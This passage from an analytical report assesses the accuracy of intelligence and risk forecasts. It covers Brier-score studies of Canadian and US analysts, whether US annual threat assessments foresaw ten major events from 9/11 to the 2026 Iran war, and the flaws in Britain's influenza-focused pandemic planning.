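| Canadian intelligence analysts | 0.016 | 13 points |
| Published documents that Lehner and colleagues graded in 2012 | 0.018 | 13 points |
| Tetlock's political experts | 0.025 | 16 points |
| US prediction market | 0.047 | 22 points |
| US intelligence reports | 0.097 | 31 points |

Mandel (2019), in *Too soon to tell*, disputed the comparison. He doubted that the five readers could set aside their own opinions, which they had written down just before reading each report. Their own forecasts correlated at 0.52 with the probabilities they attributed to the reports. Some correlation is natural, since both concern the same events. But the more accurate a reader's own forecasts were, the more accurate the forecasts that reader extracted from the reports, with a correlation of 0.98 across the five. Mandel also calculated Brier scores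 for every set of forecasts.

| Forecasts | Brier score |
|---|---|
| Readers' own forecasts, after reading the reports | 0.150 |
| Prediction market | 0.188 |
| Readers' own forecasts, before reading the reports | 0.194 |
| Probabilities that readers attributed to the reports | 0.252 |

Five people working alone did about as well as the market, which weakens the case that the wisdom of crowds explained the market's lead. A reader who ignored the reports and said 50 percent every time would have scored 0.250.

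Only 18 of the 99 events happened. Someone who had known this rate in advance and given every event an 18 percent chance would have scored about 0.15, better than the market and about the same as the best result in the table. The forecasters' main problem was therefore that they did not allow for the low base rate.

The way Stastny and Lehner wrote the questions may have contributed. In their illustration, a report warns that a country is more at risk of widespread violence, and the question is whether a clash between two groups will kill at least 100 people within a week, before a given date. The warning could be sound even if no such clash occurred. The reports' vagueness is still a problem. On 22 of the 83 questions that at least two readers answered, their interpretations of the same report differed by 50 points or more. A policymaker with only the text would have had the same difficulty.

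### Quick judgments by national security officials

Jeffrey Friedman, a political scientist at Dartmouth College, has since collected a much larger set of judgments, 63,130 in all. For *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (2025), he surveyed 1,894 military officers and civilian officials at four defense colleges and similar schools. They came from more than forty NATO allies and partners. He asked each official to estimate the chances that 30 to 40 statements were true, for example that NATO's members spend more on defense than the rest of the world combined. Most statements concerned present facts, and some concerned the future.

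The officials were badly overconfident. Statements they rated 90 percent likely were true 57 percent of the time, and those they rated 10 percent likely were true 32 percent of the time. The average Brier score was 0.280, and 68 percent of the participants scored worse than they would have by answering 50 percent every time. The officials had useful knowledge, since they gave higher probabilities to statements that were more often true, but their overconfidence canceled its value. The Canadian correction would have made the overconfidence worse by turning their 90 percent into 99.

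Officials were still overconfident when they used probability words. Statements they called "almost certain" were true 68 percent of the time. They were even more overconfident about the future than about present facts, although Friedman could not make the two sets of questions equally difficult.

The officials also tended to overestimate the likelihood of whatever the question proposed. For example, Friedman asked some of them how likely it was that the Islamist group Boko Haram had killed more civilians than ISIS since 2010, and asked others the reverse. The two average answers should add up to 100 percent. Across 280 questions, the total averaged 110 percent and exceeded 100 percent for 244 of them. An official who rates a named danger for a threat list is answering the same kind of one-sided question. Friedman recommends weighing several possible explanations or outcomes together.

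Some of the overconfidence was easy to remove. A randomly chosen group of officials spent about two minutes reading that earlier participants had been overconfident, and then scored 0.274 on average, compared with 0.291 for the others. Almost all of the improvement came from greater caution. But 0.274 is still worse than 0.250, and the officials took the survey only once, so the experiment can't show whether the effect lasts.

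These were quick answers by individuals, and Friedman presents them as a measure of intuition. An agency's published judgment goes through specialists, managers and other agencies, so it is more like the Canadian forecasts. But review doesn't guarantee accuracy, since the American reports in Stastny and Lehner's study had gone through a similar process. Agencies can also change over time. According to Friedman, Nicholas Miller studied 199 judgments about nuclear proliferation in US National Intelligence Estimates and found that they were quite overconfident at first but later improved.

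### What words cost

The best data on numerical probabilities come from the Good Judgment Project, a research team that recruited thousands of volunteers for a forecasting tournament sponsored by the US intelligence agencies. Moore and colleagues analyzed 494,552 of the volunteers' forecasts on 344 questions and found overconfidence of only 3 percent overall and 1 percent among people who had received about an hour of training and worked in teams.

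In *The Value of Precision in Geopolitical Forecasting*, Friedman, Baker and colleagues (2015) used the project's data to measure how much accuracy is lost when analysts express probabilities in words. They took 764,448 numerical forecasts on 288 questions and rounded each one to the midpoint of the range that a verbal expression covers. A phrase such as "we judge" means only that something is more likely than not, so they rounded every forecast above 50 percent to 75 percent and every one below to 25 percent. They then recalculated the Brier scores.

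| Form of expression | Number of ranges | Average increase in Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| "We judge" or "we assess" | 2 | 29.2% |
| Low, moderate or high confidence | 3 | over 10% |
| Official probability words | 7 | about 1–2% |

The most skilled forecasters lost the most accuracy from rounding. For the top 2 percent, rounding to two ranges raised the Brier score by more than 500 percent on average. Good forecasters often give very low probabilities to events that don't happen. A forecast of 2 percent for such an event scores 0.0004, but rounding it to 25 percent raises the score to 0.0625.

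The loss of accuracy from using the seven official terms is small, but Friedman and colleagues found it again in the published version of the study, which used 888,328 forecasts. This loss is a minimum because the calculation assumes that readers know the official ranges and apply them, and the Canadian research suggests that they often don't. The calculation also excludes sentences saying that something "could" happen, since they give no range to round to. Agencies would therefore gain most by replacing such sentences with terms from the scale, and then by printing the number next to the term.

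### Do these results apply to annual lists?

The Canadian results are most relevant to the ATA's statements about the coming year. Both sets of forecasts deal with foreign politics over a short period, and both let analysts choose much of what they forecast. Discrimination in the Canadian forecasts was about the same for periods shorter and longer than six months. But those forecasts looked no more than about a year ahead, so the results are little help in judging American estimates for 2035 or the five-year periods in the NRR.

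Lehner, Michelson and Adelman come closest to a test of public annual documents. They graded 144 forecast events from the declassified main judgments of two US National Intelligence Estimates and from eight reports by the private companies Jane's and Stratfor, most of them annual forecasts for single countries. The text implied a chance of about 80 percent for 34 events, of which 28 (82 percent) happened, and about 60 percent for 15 events, of which 7 (47 percent) happened. On average, the implied chances differed from the actual rates by about 10 percentage points. That is respectable for documents that don't state numerical probabilities, but most of the documents came from companies, and the study counted only events with a clear outcome.

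The ATA's vague wording makes it harder to score than the Canadian reports, in which analysts used terms with fixed values. But governments can collect numerical forecasts separately. Britain has done so since April 2020 in an internal tournament called Cosmic Bazaar. The Economist's *How spooks are turning to superforecasting in the Cosmic Bazaar* (2021) describes how civil servants, diplomats, police officers and spies forecast events there, such as whether China will invade Taiwan by a particular date.

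The Canadian analysts may also have scored well in large part because things often stayed the same. Both forecasts that Mandel and Barnes quote predict no change: no offensive war, and no stronger alliance between a country and a group that distrust each other. Such forecasts are useful and usually right, because most wars and alliances that people worry about in a given half-year don't happen. The base rate near 40 or 60 percent doesn't show how often things changed, because the researchers counted "President X will not be elected" as an event that happened if the president lost. A better benchmark would be a rule that always predicts no change. Analysts who beat that rule could be expected to warn of a break with the past, which is the purpose of a threat list.

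The Brier score is a weak test of forecasts about rare dangers. Suppose each risk in a register has a true chance of 3 percent. Officials who forecast 3 percent for every risk will score 0.029 on average, those who forecast zero will score 0.030, and those who forecast 10 percent will score 0.034. All three results look far better than the Canadian 0.074, although the second group has given no warning and the third has overstated every danger more than threefold. Brier scores are comparable only between forecasters who answered the same questions.

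The average also gives every event equal weight. The Canadian forecasts covered the Middle East and Africa through the end of 2011, the year of the Arab uprisings. If the analysts had given one of those revolutions a 5 percent chance, the error would have added only 0.0006 to the average score of their 1,514 forecasts. The score would not have changed at all if they had made no forecast about it.

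## Which major events did the US assessments see coming?

American officials named the danger in advance for five of ten major events since 2001. They missed four others, and the war with Iran that began in 2026 is hard to grade. None of the warnings included a numerical probability, and even when officials named the threat, they often misjudged how events would develop. The ten events are the September 2001 attacks, the 2008 financial crisis, the Arab uprisings, Russia's seizure of Crimea, the Islamic State's capture of Mosul, Covid-19, the fall of Kabul, the 2022 invasion of Ukraine, the Hamas attack of October 2023 and the Iran war. The ATA dates from 2006, so the relevant text for 2001 is the CIA director's annual testimony.

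### The September 2001 attacks

On 7 February 2001, seven months before the September 11 attacks, CIA director George Tenet began his review of threats with terrorism. He told the Senate Intelligence Committee (2001) that Osama bin Laden and his network were "the most immediate and serious threat." Tenet said that terrorists were turning from guarded government sites to "softer targets that provide opportunities for mass casualties" and were using simultaneous attacks. The Los Angeles Times' *Tenet Puts Bin Laden First Among a World of Threats* also quotes him as saying that bin Laden could plan multiple attacks "with little or no warning."

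This was very good strategic warning. Tenet named the group, put it first and described in general terms what it would do. He gave no date, and his remarks on terrorism did not mention hijacked airliners or a target in the United States. He also assured the senators that American agencies had kept terrorists off balance in most instances, which may have made the warning sound less urgent.

People judged the warning differently after the attacks. Kwame Holman reported for PBS that when Tenet returned to the committee in February 2002, its Democratic chairman and Republican vice chairman both called the attacks a failure of intelligence. The CIA included the 2001 testimony on its web page of *Public Statements on Terrorism and Usama bin Laden since July 1997*. Both the committee's leaders and the CIA had a point, because the agencies had given strategic warning but no tactical warning.

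### Pandemic warnings before 2020

The agencies had warned of a pandemic long before Covid-19. In the *Annual Threat Assessment of the Director of National Intelligence*, McConnell (2008) called a severe influenza pandemic the most pressing infectious disease challenge for the United States. He added that even a fairly limited outbreak, such as SARS in 2003, could have widespread effects. His successor as Director, Dennis Blair, repeated the influenza warning in February 2009. By late March a new strain was spreading, and thousands of American travelers had been exposed before anyone knew of it.

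Blair (2010), in *Annual Threat Assessment of the US Intelligence Community*, wrote that the world's focus on H5N1 bird flu from Asia had drawn attention and money away from the possibility that a different virus would emerge from a different animal in another region. He concluded that nobody could predict which health threat would come next, and that governments should not aim their surveillance at only one.

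The February 2018 assessment followed that advice better than the next one. Director Coats warned of "a severe global health emergency" that could cause major economic and social disruption. He listed the coronavirus that causes Middle East respiratory syndrome among the pathogens with pandemic potential. In January 2019, in the last edition before Covid-19, he wrote that the United States and the world would remain vulnerable to "the next flu pandemic or large-scale outbreak of a contagious disease." He said such an outbreak could kill or disable people in massive numbers and severely damage the world economy.

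Coats was right about the kind of event and its scale. But "remain vulnerable" is not a probability, and the sentence would have been true in any year, so a budget official could not have used it to decide when to buy masks. Both editions also mentioned that an outbreak would increase calls on the United States for support, but Coats did not describe overwhelmed hospitals or closed schools at home, where Covid-19 killed more than a million people. The 2019 warning also came late in his review of global threats, after organized crime and energy. The public hearing due in early 2020 might have brought a newer warning, but it did not take place.

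### Three armies: Mosul, Kabul and Ukraine

In three of the ten cases, officials identified the attacker but misjudged how well the defenders would fight.

The group then known as the Islamic State of Iraq and the Levant (ISIL) took Mosul, a city of more than a million people, in June 2014. Director James Clapper had presented that year's joint assessment on 29 January. Al-Monitor (2014) quotes his forecast for the Middle East, that "political uncertainty and violence will probably increase in the region in 2014." The forecast has a deadline and a probability word, but almost any bad year in the region would fulfill it.

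Two weeks later, Clapper (2014) was more specific, telling senators that ISIL was one of the three most effective of more than 1,500 insurgent groups in Syria. By then the group's advance in Iraq was public knowledge. At the same hearing of the Senate Armed Services Committee (2014), the chairman, Carl Levin, noted that militants affiliated with al-Qaeda had seized parts of Fallujah and Ramadi. He attributed this partly to the Iraqi government's failure to reach out to Sunnis.

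The best forecast came from Michael Flynn, director of the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA). His testimony, printed in the Senate Armed Services Committee's *Current and Future Worldwide Threats to the National Security* (2014), said that the group "probably will attempt to take territory in Iraq and Syria" that year. He was right about the group, the year and the attempt to take territory. But he was speaking for one agency, and he did not predict that Iraqi divisions would abandon a major city to a much smaller force. Clapper told a newspaper columnist that September that the agencies had overestimated the Iraqi army, and he called the will to fight "an imponderable."

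In 2010 Blair wrongly judged that al-Qaeda in Iraq, from which ISIL grew, was unlikely to reignite sectarian conflict. But he added that Sunni Arabs would reconsider violence if a Shia-led government seemed to support oppressive policies against them. That condition described fairly well what Levin complained of four years later, so anyone who remembered only the forecast would have been misled.

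The Afghan army collapsed even faster. The April 2021 assessment said the Afghan government "will struggle to hold the Taliban at bay if the coalition withdraws support." Analysts thought a peace deal unlikely in the next year and expected the Taliban to gain ground. ODNI released the assessment on 13 April, and the next day President Biden announced that all American troops would leave. The Taliban entered Kabul on 15 August.

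The analysts had the actor, the direction and the cause right, and they gave their warning in time for the decision it concerned. They were wrong about the speed, which mattered a great deal to the people who had to plan an evacuation. Saying that a government "will struggle" suggests that it will last beyond the summer. General Mark Milley, the top American military officer, said afterward that he had seen nothing to indicate a collapse in 11 days.

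The US assessment gave a clear and correct warning of Russia's invasion of Ukraine. CSIS's *Lessons from The Intelligence Community's Annual Threat Assessment* (2022) quotes the text as it stood on 21 January 2022, about five weeks before the invasion. The quoted passage begins, "Russia continues to prepare for a military attack against Ukraine." The analysts counted well over 100,000 troops near the border, including forces in Belarus and Crimea, and added that Moscow was sending more. They gave no date for an attack, and China still came first in the document. Senators from both parties praised the agencies for the warning.

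The public did not read that text until March, after the invasion. If only published editions count, the last one before the war was from April 2021, and it gave a much weaker warning. In it, analysts expected Russia to "continue destabilization efforts against Ukraine." But the government had spent the winter declassifying intelligence about Russia's plans and announcing it separately, so the later publication date hardly affected what allies knew.

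Officials were much less accurate about the war itself. In early February 2022, they told reporters that Kyiv could fall within days. At the Senate hearing on 10 March, Scott Berrier, then director of the DIA, said he had questioned the Ukrainians' will to fight and called this "a bad assessment on my part." According to CSIS, the agency heads told Congress that month that a pro-Russian government in Kyiv would face a lasting insurgency. That judgment allowed for a Russian occupation of the capital, which never happened. Officials were right that sanctions were unlikely to stop President Putin and that Russian forces would fight with fewer restraints.

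American analysts therefore overestimated two armies that the United States had trained and underestimated one that it was helping to train. Because the errors went in both directions, they don't show a simple bias toward alarm or comfort. Both kinds were harmful. Officials may put off an evacuation if they expect an ally to hold out for months, or hesitate to send weapons if they expect it to lose within days.

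### The financial crisis

The 47-page assessment that McConnell presented on 5 February 2008 did not mention American mortgages or Western banks. The American recession had already begun, and Britain had seen a run on one of its banks the previous September. The investment bank Lehman Brothers failed seven months after the presentation. McConnell was concerned that Russia, China and the oil exporters might use their "market access to exert financial leverage to achieve political ends." He also mentioned credit problems at Chinese banks and warned that a sudden slowdown in China could expose weaknesses in the world economy. He mentioned the global slowdown only to explain why oil prices remained high despite it.

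The intelligence agencies soon treated the financial crisis as part of their job, although their focus is foreign threats and most economists had missed the crisis too. According to The Washington Post's *Financial Crisis Called Top Security Threat to U.S* (2009), Blair told senators in February 2009 that instability caused by the crisis had replaced terrorism as the primary near-term threat, and that about a quarter of the world's countries had already experienced some instability because of it. The subject went from absent to the top of the list in a year, but only after the damage had occurred.

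### The Arab uprisings

On 2 February 2010, ten months before protests began in Tunisia, Blair presented the last assessment before the uprisings. It had no section on Tunisia, Egypt or Libya, whose rulers fell in 2011. He mentioned Egypt as a mediator between Palestinian factions. He wrote that Syria's president, Bashar al-Asad, "has strengthened his hold on power," though he also noted broad dissatisfaction with the economy and quiet resentment among the Sunni majority. A civil war began in Syria the following year. Asad stayed in office until December 2024, so the statement was not exactly false, but it gave no hint that he would have to fight a civil war to keep power.

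Blair did foresee unrest in North Africa, but in a passage on the effects of climate change up to 2030. It mentions high unemployment, frequent unrest in cities and local collapses of government. A generous reader could credit him with predicting the form of the unrest, but he had the wrong cause and a horizon of twenty years. He did better on Yemen, where the president also lost power. He described a weak economy, an insurgency and a secessionist movement there, and reported that neighboring states feared the country could destabilize the region.

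In 2001 Tenet had drawn the senators' attention to population pressure, wider access to information and poor economic prospects in the Middle East, all of which help explain the uprisings. But a warning that goes unrepeated for years is of little use to an official who reads the latest assessment, so only the last edition before an event should count. According to VOA News' *US Official Refutes Criticism of Intelligence Community on Mideast Turmoil* (2011), Clapper told a House committee on 10 February 2011 that he rejected criticism that the agencies had failed to monitor or predict events in Egypt adequately. Whatever the agencies told the President in secret, the public assessment supports the critics.

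### Crimea

In the assessment that Clapper presented on 29 January 2014, the agencies gave no warning that Russia might take Ukrainian territory. Ukraine had by then seen two months of mass protests, and Russian troops began to seize Crimea four weeks later. Excerpts in the Atlantic Council's *US Intelligence Community’s Threat Assessment of Russia* (2014) show that the discussion of Russia opened with domestic politics. The agencies judged that Putin's crackdown had "defused the popular challenge to his hold on power," then turned to local elections and ethnic tension. For the rest of Europe, they began with a trade agreement, the European Parliament's elections and the withdrawal from Afghanistan, according to the Atlantic Council's *US Intelligence Community’s Assessment of Threats in Europe* (2014).

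The immediate cause, the flight of Ukraine's president, came only in late February, and Putin may not have decided until then, so it would be unfair to expect the agencies to have forecast the date. But they could have warned that Russia was able and perhaps willing to act this way, as they had in 2010. Blair wrote that year that Moscow could militarily dominate the former Soviet states, that it regarded them as a zone of privileged interests, and that its army was developing forces for rapid use on Russia's borders.

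### The Hamas attack and the war with Iran

On 7 October 2023 Hamas fighters broke out of Gaza and killed about 1,200 people in Israel. In the assessment published that March, the agencies had described the danger to Israel as coming mainly from Iran, its missiles and the armed groups it supports. Iran's link to Hamas was well known, and in 2010 Blair had described how Iran gave the group money, weapons and training. But the March assessment contained no warning of a large attack from Gaza. Israel's own services, which were much closer, also missed it. The attack still counts as a miss for the US agencies because it led to a regional war in which American forces came under fire.

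ODNI's *2025 Annual Threat Assessment of the U.S. Intelligence Community* (2025), published in March, did not forecast the war that the United States and Israel began against Iran at the end of February 2026. The 2026 edition came out after the fighting had started, so the 2025 edition is the one to check. In it, the agencies judged that Iran "is not building a nuclear weapon" and that its leader wanted to avoid a wider direct conflict with the United States. Geopolitical Futures' *America's New Threat Assessment* (2025) summarized that edition as ranking China the biggest threat.

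But the United States and its ally decided when the war with Iran would begin, and the agencies do not publish forecasts of their own President's choices. Their judgment that Iran wanted to avoid war could be correct even though war came, so the case is a poor test of the analysts. It does show that the assessments, as lists of foreign threats, leave out dangers that depend mainly on what the United States does.

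### The ten events compared

In the table, "outcome" is whether officials foresaw how the event would develop. Judgments for Mosul combine the January assessment with the February testimony.

| Event | Last assessment | Threat named? | Probability or timing | Form | Outcome | Prominence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2001 attacks | February 2001 | Yes | "Immediate" | Partly right | Mass casualties foreseen | First |
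| Financial crisis, 2008 | February 2008 | No | None | Missed | Missed | Absent |
| Arab uprisings, 2010–11 | February 2010 | No | Unrest by 2030 | Missed | Missed | Brief, near the end |
| Crimea, 2014 | January 2014 | No | None | Missed | Missed | Absent |
| Mosul, June 2014 | January–February 2014 | Yes | Probable in 2014 | Right | Army's collapse missed | One topic among many |
| Covid-19, 2020 | January 2019 | Yes | None | Right | Global damage foreseen, American toll missed | Late |
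| Kabul, August 2021 | April 2021 | Yes | Next year, if troops left | Right | Speed missed | Near the end |
| Ukraine, February 2022 | Text of January 2022 | Yes | Preparations under way | Right | Ukrainian resistance missed | Behind China |
| Hamas attack, October 2023 | March 2023 | No | None | Missed | Missed | Absent |
| War with Iran, 2026 | March 2025 | Iran, but not a war | None | Missed | Missed | Behind China |

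The assessments were more useful for following known dangers than for finding new ones. In four of the five successes, an identified enemy was already attacking or assembling its forces. The fifth was the Covid-19 pandemic, a kind of hazard that recurs every few decades. Each of the four misses involved the failure of something that officials had treated as stable or had not examined.

How prominently the assessments featured a threat was a poor guide to whether it would materialize. Of the five successes, only bin Laden's network was at the top of the list before it struck, and two of the others appeared late in the document. We should be cautious about such successes, partly because, as CSIS points out, the agencies have an incentive to mention every global problem at least in passing, in case someone later accuses them of missing it.

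### Threats that led the lists

The assessments can also be tested in reverse, by looking at threats that officials stressed for years. *World Politics Review* columnist Michael Cohen wrote in 2016 that the annual assessment was fear-mongering and often overstated threats. *Making the Most of the Worldwide Threat Assessment* (2016), a reply in the same magazine, argued that a threat assessment is supposed to focus on what could go wrong. That reasonably defends the choice of subject matter, but it doesn't show whether the warnings were accurate.

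**Terrorism with unconventional weapons.** In 2001 Tenet said that many of the 29 officially designated terrorist organizations were keenly interested in chemical and biological capabilities. *Converging Dangers in a Post 9/11 World* (Tenet 2002) stressed the danger of terrorism with weapons of mass destruction. McConnell wrote in 2008 that al-Qaeda would keep trying to acquire and use such weapons, including nuclear ones.

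No terrorist group has carried out a mass-casualty attack on the United States with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The anthrax letters of autumn 2001 killed five people, but the FBI concluded that an American government scientist had sent them. ISIL later used chlorine and mustard agent in Iraq and Syria, though its guns and bombs killed far more people there. The assessments were therefore right that terrorists wanted such weapons, but the catastrophe that readers would have inferred has not happened.

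Prevention may be part of the reason. Blair reported in 2010 that counterterrorism had dealt a significant blow to al-Qaeda's near-term efforts to develop a sophisticated capability, and by then the group had lost its bases in Afghanistan. The warning should be recorded as "possibly prevented," and the danger remains. McConnell deserves credit for a more modest judgment in the same passage, that an attack with conventional explosives was the most probable. Because the assessments gave no probabilities, we can't tell whether the agencies gave the unconventional threat too much weight.

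**Destructive cyberattacks.** Tenet warned in 2001 that attacks on information systems could bring a distant conflict to "America's heartland." Blair opened his 2010 assessment with the subject. In January 2014, the agencies judged that the likelihood of an attack that deletes data or disables systems "will increase" (reprinted in Atlantic Council 2014). They didn't say how likely such an attack already was, but attacks of this kind followed within the year. Hackers working for Iran wiped computers at a Las Vegas casino company in February, and North Korean hackers did the same to Sony Pictures in November.

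Attacks on infrastructure have been more limited. Russian hackers cut off electricity to part of Ukraine in 2015. In 2021 the operator of the largest American fuel pipeline shut it down for several days after criminals attacked the company. No foreign government has caused a long, widespread failure of American power or water.

Before Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine, too, there was less cyber conflict than many people expected. CSIS reports that General Paul Nakasone, director of the National Security Agency, suggested to senators that years of defensive work since the 2015 attack on Ukraine's power grid deserved some of the credit. Deterrence may also have protected the United States, since an attack on its power grid would invite retaliation. Russia did disable part of a satellite network on the day of the invasion. The warning has so far come true only in its milder form, though the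 severe form is still possible.

Officials kept **another large al-Qaeda attack** near the top of their list of threats for a decade after 2001, but al-Qaeda never repeated an attack on the scale of September 11 in the United States. There is good evidence of prevention. McConnell pointed to plots that American and allied services had broken up in Denmark and Germany in 2007. In 2009 the FBI arrested Najibullah Zazi, whom al-Qaeda had trained in Pakistan and who had tested homemade explosives in the United States. That December a passenger with a bomb from al-Qaeda's branch in Yemen failed to bring down an airliner, and luck played a part in that failure. In 2010 Blair expected violence by homegrown jihadists to persist but remain sporadic, which fairly described the following years.

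**Long-range missiles.** Tenet told the senators in 2001 that Iran could test an intercontinental missile "in the next few years" and that Iraq, with foreign help, could develop one within a decade. Iran had still not tested one two decades later. The 2003 invasion, which the agencies' mistaken judgments about Iraq's other weapons helped to justify, ended the possibility that Iraq would develop one. Tenet's warning about the two countries was a false alarm if "could" counts as a forecast, and otherwise it gave Congress very little information. North Korea, the third country he discussed, did test an intercontinental missile in 2017.

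### How much ten events can show

No published study appears to have scored the whole series of annual assessments. *Assessing estimative accuracy* quotes another scholar as saying that "no one knows" how well American intelligence performs in general.

The closest equivalent for the ATA is praise from specialists. Sydney Seiler, writing for CSIS in 2024, found the assessments impressively successful on North Korea. He credits them with stressing the country's uranium enrichment in 2008 and with doubting, around the 2019 Hanoi summit, that Kim Jong Un would give up important parts of his nuclear program. Both judgments hold up well. But Seiler chose the examples and had been the National Intelligence Council's officer for North Korea, so he was judging work close to his own.

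Five out of ten is not a reliable success rate, because the events are not a random sample and most are famous partly for having surprised people. Even if they were random, the usual 95 percent interval would run from about 19 to 81 percent. The count also depends on which events are included, and adding two from 2008 would make it seven out of twelve. McConnell's text that year called Georgia's separatist regions "potential flashpoints," and Russia went to war with Georgia over one of them six months later. He also expected the Pakistani group Lashkar-e-Taiba to continue its attacks in India and named transportation networks as a possible target. That November, its gunmen attacked Mumbai, including the main railway station.

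Blair made the most precise forecast in either document. In 2010 he defined a mass killing as the deliberate killing of at least 1,000 unarmed civilians by a state or groups it sponsors, and wrote that over five years a new one was "most likely to occur in Southern Sudan." The region became independent in 2011. In December 2013 government soldiers began killing civilians of the Nuer ethnic group in the capital, and a civil war followed. The forecast was right, and its definition, period and ranking made it easy to check. Blair did not single out Syria, where the government's forces soon killed far more people. Adding other events, such as the civil war in Ethiopia, would lower the count. CSIS noted that the 2022 edition barely mentioned that war, which CSIS said had caused more than half a million deaths.

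The ten events can support narrower conclusions. The assessments gave no numerical probability for any of them, and because this is a fact about the documents, it does not depend on which events were chosen. The three misjudged armies are weaker evidence because there are so few, but Clapper and Berrier both acknowledged the error.

The comparison cannot show whether the agencies did better than a careful newspaper reader, or than a rule that every threat will stay as it is. It also cannot show what the agencies told the President. Blair's public section on Yemen, for example, is one paragraph long and refers the senators to a classified statement for the rest.

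## Why was Britain unprepared for a pandemic it ranked first?

From 2005 until Covid-19 arrived, British officials consistently described pandemic influenza as the country's most significant civil emergency risk. They were right to put a pandemic first, but they assumed that it would be influenza and that little could stop it from spreading, and the country was not ready for a coronavirus. Hallett, who chaired the public inquiry, concluded in July 2024 that Britain had "prepared for the wrong pandemic." Government auditors had already found that most public bodies had inadequate plans for any pandemic, including influenza.

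### Two scenarios and nothing in between

Before Covid-19, the classified risk assessment had only two scenarios for infectious disease in people: an influenza pandemic and an outbreak of an "emerging infectious disease" other than influenza. Hallett compares the reasonable worst case for each in three editions.

| Edition | Influenza: deaths | Influenza: people ill | Other emerging disease: deaths | Other emerging disease: people ill |
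|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 750,000 | half the population | 200 | 2,000 |
| 2016 | 750,000 | 30 million | 101–1,000 | 2,000–10,000 |
| 2019 | 820,000 | 32.8 million | 200 | 2,000 |

In the 2019 edition, the worst plausible influenza pandemic would kill about 4,000 times as many people as the worst plausible outbreak of any other new disease. Covid-19 killed more than 200,000 people in the UK, according to the Department of Health and Social Care's *Pandemic Preparedness Strategy* (2026). That is about a thousand times the 2019 figure for other new diseases. It is also about a quarter of the influenza figure, even with lockdowns, which the influenza scenario left out.

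The low figures came from SARS, a coronavirus that spread to more than two dozen countries in 2002 and 2003 before health authorities contained it. In 2013 an expert committee advised the health department that another event of that kind was probable, but said it could not estimate likelihood or impact beyond that. The department nevertheless used SARS as its only model, so its figure of 200 deaths did not reflect the experts' uncertainty about how bad such a disease could be.

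A planner who read both entries would reasonably conclude that only influenza could cause a pandemic, and that a few specialist hospitals could handle anything else. Local planners also focused on influenza. *The government's preparedness for the COVID-19 pandemic* (2021), a report by the National Audit Office, Parliament's independent auditor, found that all 38 local emergency planning groups in England listed an influenza pandemic as a significant risk in their public risk registers, but only 17 listed emerging infectious diseases.

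Officials also left countermeasures out of the influenza scenario, and in the other scenario they assumed that basic contact tracing would end the outbreak. They had no scenario in which a new disease spread across the country and tracing on a very large scale might slow it, so neither entry gave anyone a reason to build a tracing system that large.

### The right category in the wrong form

A government can rank a category of threat correctly and still be wrong about the form it will take. The rank helps it decide how much attention and money the threat deserves, but it needs to know the form to decide what to buy. For influenza, British officials had stockpiled antiviral drugs and signed an advance contract for vaccines. For rarer and deadlier infections such as Ebola, they had six specialist treatment centers in England.

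Covid-19 fitted neither set of preparations. It killed a much smaller share of patients than Ebola, people without symptoms could spread it, and there was no stockpiled drug to treat it. The first British patients went to the specialist centers, but in March 2020 officials removed Covid-19 from the category those centers served. That month the public health agency also gave up comprehensive contact tracing because infections were rising too fast. The assessments therefore did well to rank a pandemic so prominently and fairly well at estimating its scale, but they did badly at anticipating its form. The UK government's *National Risk Register* (2020), published during the pandemic, acknowledged that known risks "can materialise in novel or surprising ways."

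Hindsight makes it easy to judge Britain too harshly. Experts across the West had advised that influenza was the greatest large-scale health risk, and the National Audit Office found that many other countries had also planned for no pandemic other than influenza. Several witnesses told the inquiry that Covid-19 was a "black swan," an event that nobody could reasonably have foreseen.

Hallett rejected that description, because two earlier coronaviruses, SARS and Middle East respiratory syndrome (MERS), had made a coronavirus pandemic foreseeable. Officials had also rehearsed for coronavirus outbreaks. In 2015 an international exercise simulated a new coronavirus in a fictional South American country, and in 2016 English health bodies practiced contact tracing and quarantine for an imagined MERS outbreak. The official estimate of 3 percent a year was based on three pandemics, all influenza,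 so it left out HIV, which DHSC now calls the last major non-respiratory pandemic to affect the UK.

### Four flaws that affected influenza planning too

Hallett found five flaws in the assessments, including their reliance on a single pandemic scenario. The other four would have done harm even if the pandemic had been influenza.

Officials concentrated on coping with the effects of a pandemic and gave little thought to preventing its spread. They left countermeasures out of the influenza scenario because the effect of these measures would depend on the virus. That was sensible for estimating how many hospital beds or mortuary spaces the country might need, but planners came to treat the resulting death toll as inevitable. If 820,000 people would die whatever the government did, paying for testing laboratories would achieve little. Matt Hancock, the health secretary when Covid-19 arrived,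 called this a failure of "doctrine." Chris Whitty, the chief medical officer for England, partly agreed but thought the government also needed a practical plan for when everything else had failed.

Officials knew about the problem. In 2013 Mark Walport, then the chief scientific adviser, wrote to the prime minister that officials used the assessment fairly well to handle emergencies but inconsistently to prevent them. He raised the point twice more in 2014. In 2017 the board overseeing the next edition agreed that supporting prevention was admirable but recorded that doing so "should not reduce the agility of the document."

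Another flaw was that officials mostly assessed emergencies one at a time and paid little attention to how one could lead to another. In a pandemic, much of the damage can come from the response. A government that closes businesses to protect health may have to borrow heavily to support incomes, which can leave less to spend on health care for years. In 2011 officials estimated that an influenza pandemic would cost the economy £28 billion if half the workforce missed a week and a half of work. By July 2021 the estimated lifetime cost of the government's Covid-19 measures was £370 billion, according to the National Audit Office. The two figures are not directly comparable, because the first is lost output and the second is mostly public spending, which the 2011 estimate left out.

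The 2019 assessment mentioned that a pandemic could disrupt schools, finance, food supplies and transport. But the government had no detailed plans for supporting jobs, closing schools on a large scale or protecting the most vulnerable people at home. Patrick Vallance, Walport's successor, warned in July 2019 that the method did not capture the connections between risks well enough. About six months before the virus reached Britain, the official in charge agreed to look into this.

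Officials also had a narrow idea of who was vulnerable. The harm from a disease depends on the disease, how many people it reaches and how well they can withstand it. The assessments took account of age and existing illness but largely ignored poverty and other social conditions. Planners could not tell from a single national death toll where deaths would be concentrated or who would need help to stay at home. Separate assessments for Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland might have helped, but the Scottish government's only edition, from 2018, did little more than replace the UK's population figures with Scottish ones.

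Finally, officials did not connect the assessment to what the country could do. Hallett recommends that a government use the risk to decide which capabilities it needs, then recalculate the risk based on the capabilities it has. A country that can test, trace and isolate people on a large scale faces less danger from the same virus. But Britain's influenza scenario ignored countermeasures, so a department's investment in such a system would not have reduced the scenario's estimated deaths.

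### The plan that nobody could find

From 2008 to 2019, officials repeatedly wrote in the assessments that the health department had a national contingency plan for SARS, and that it would be the basis for dealing with any future outbreak. When the inquiry asked for the plan, the government did not produce a UK-wide plan for SARS, MERS or any other disease of that type.

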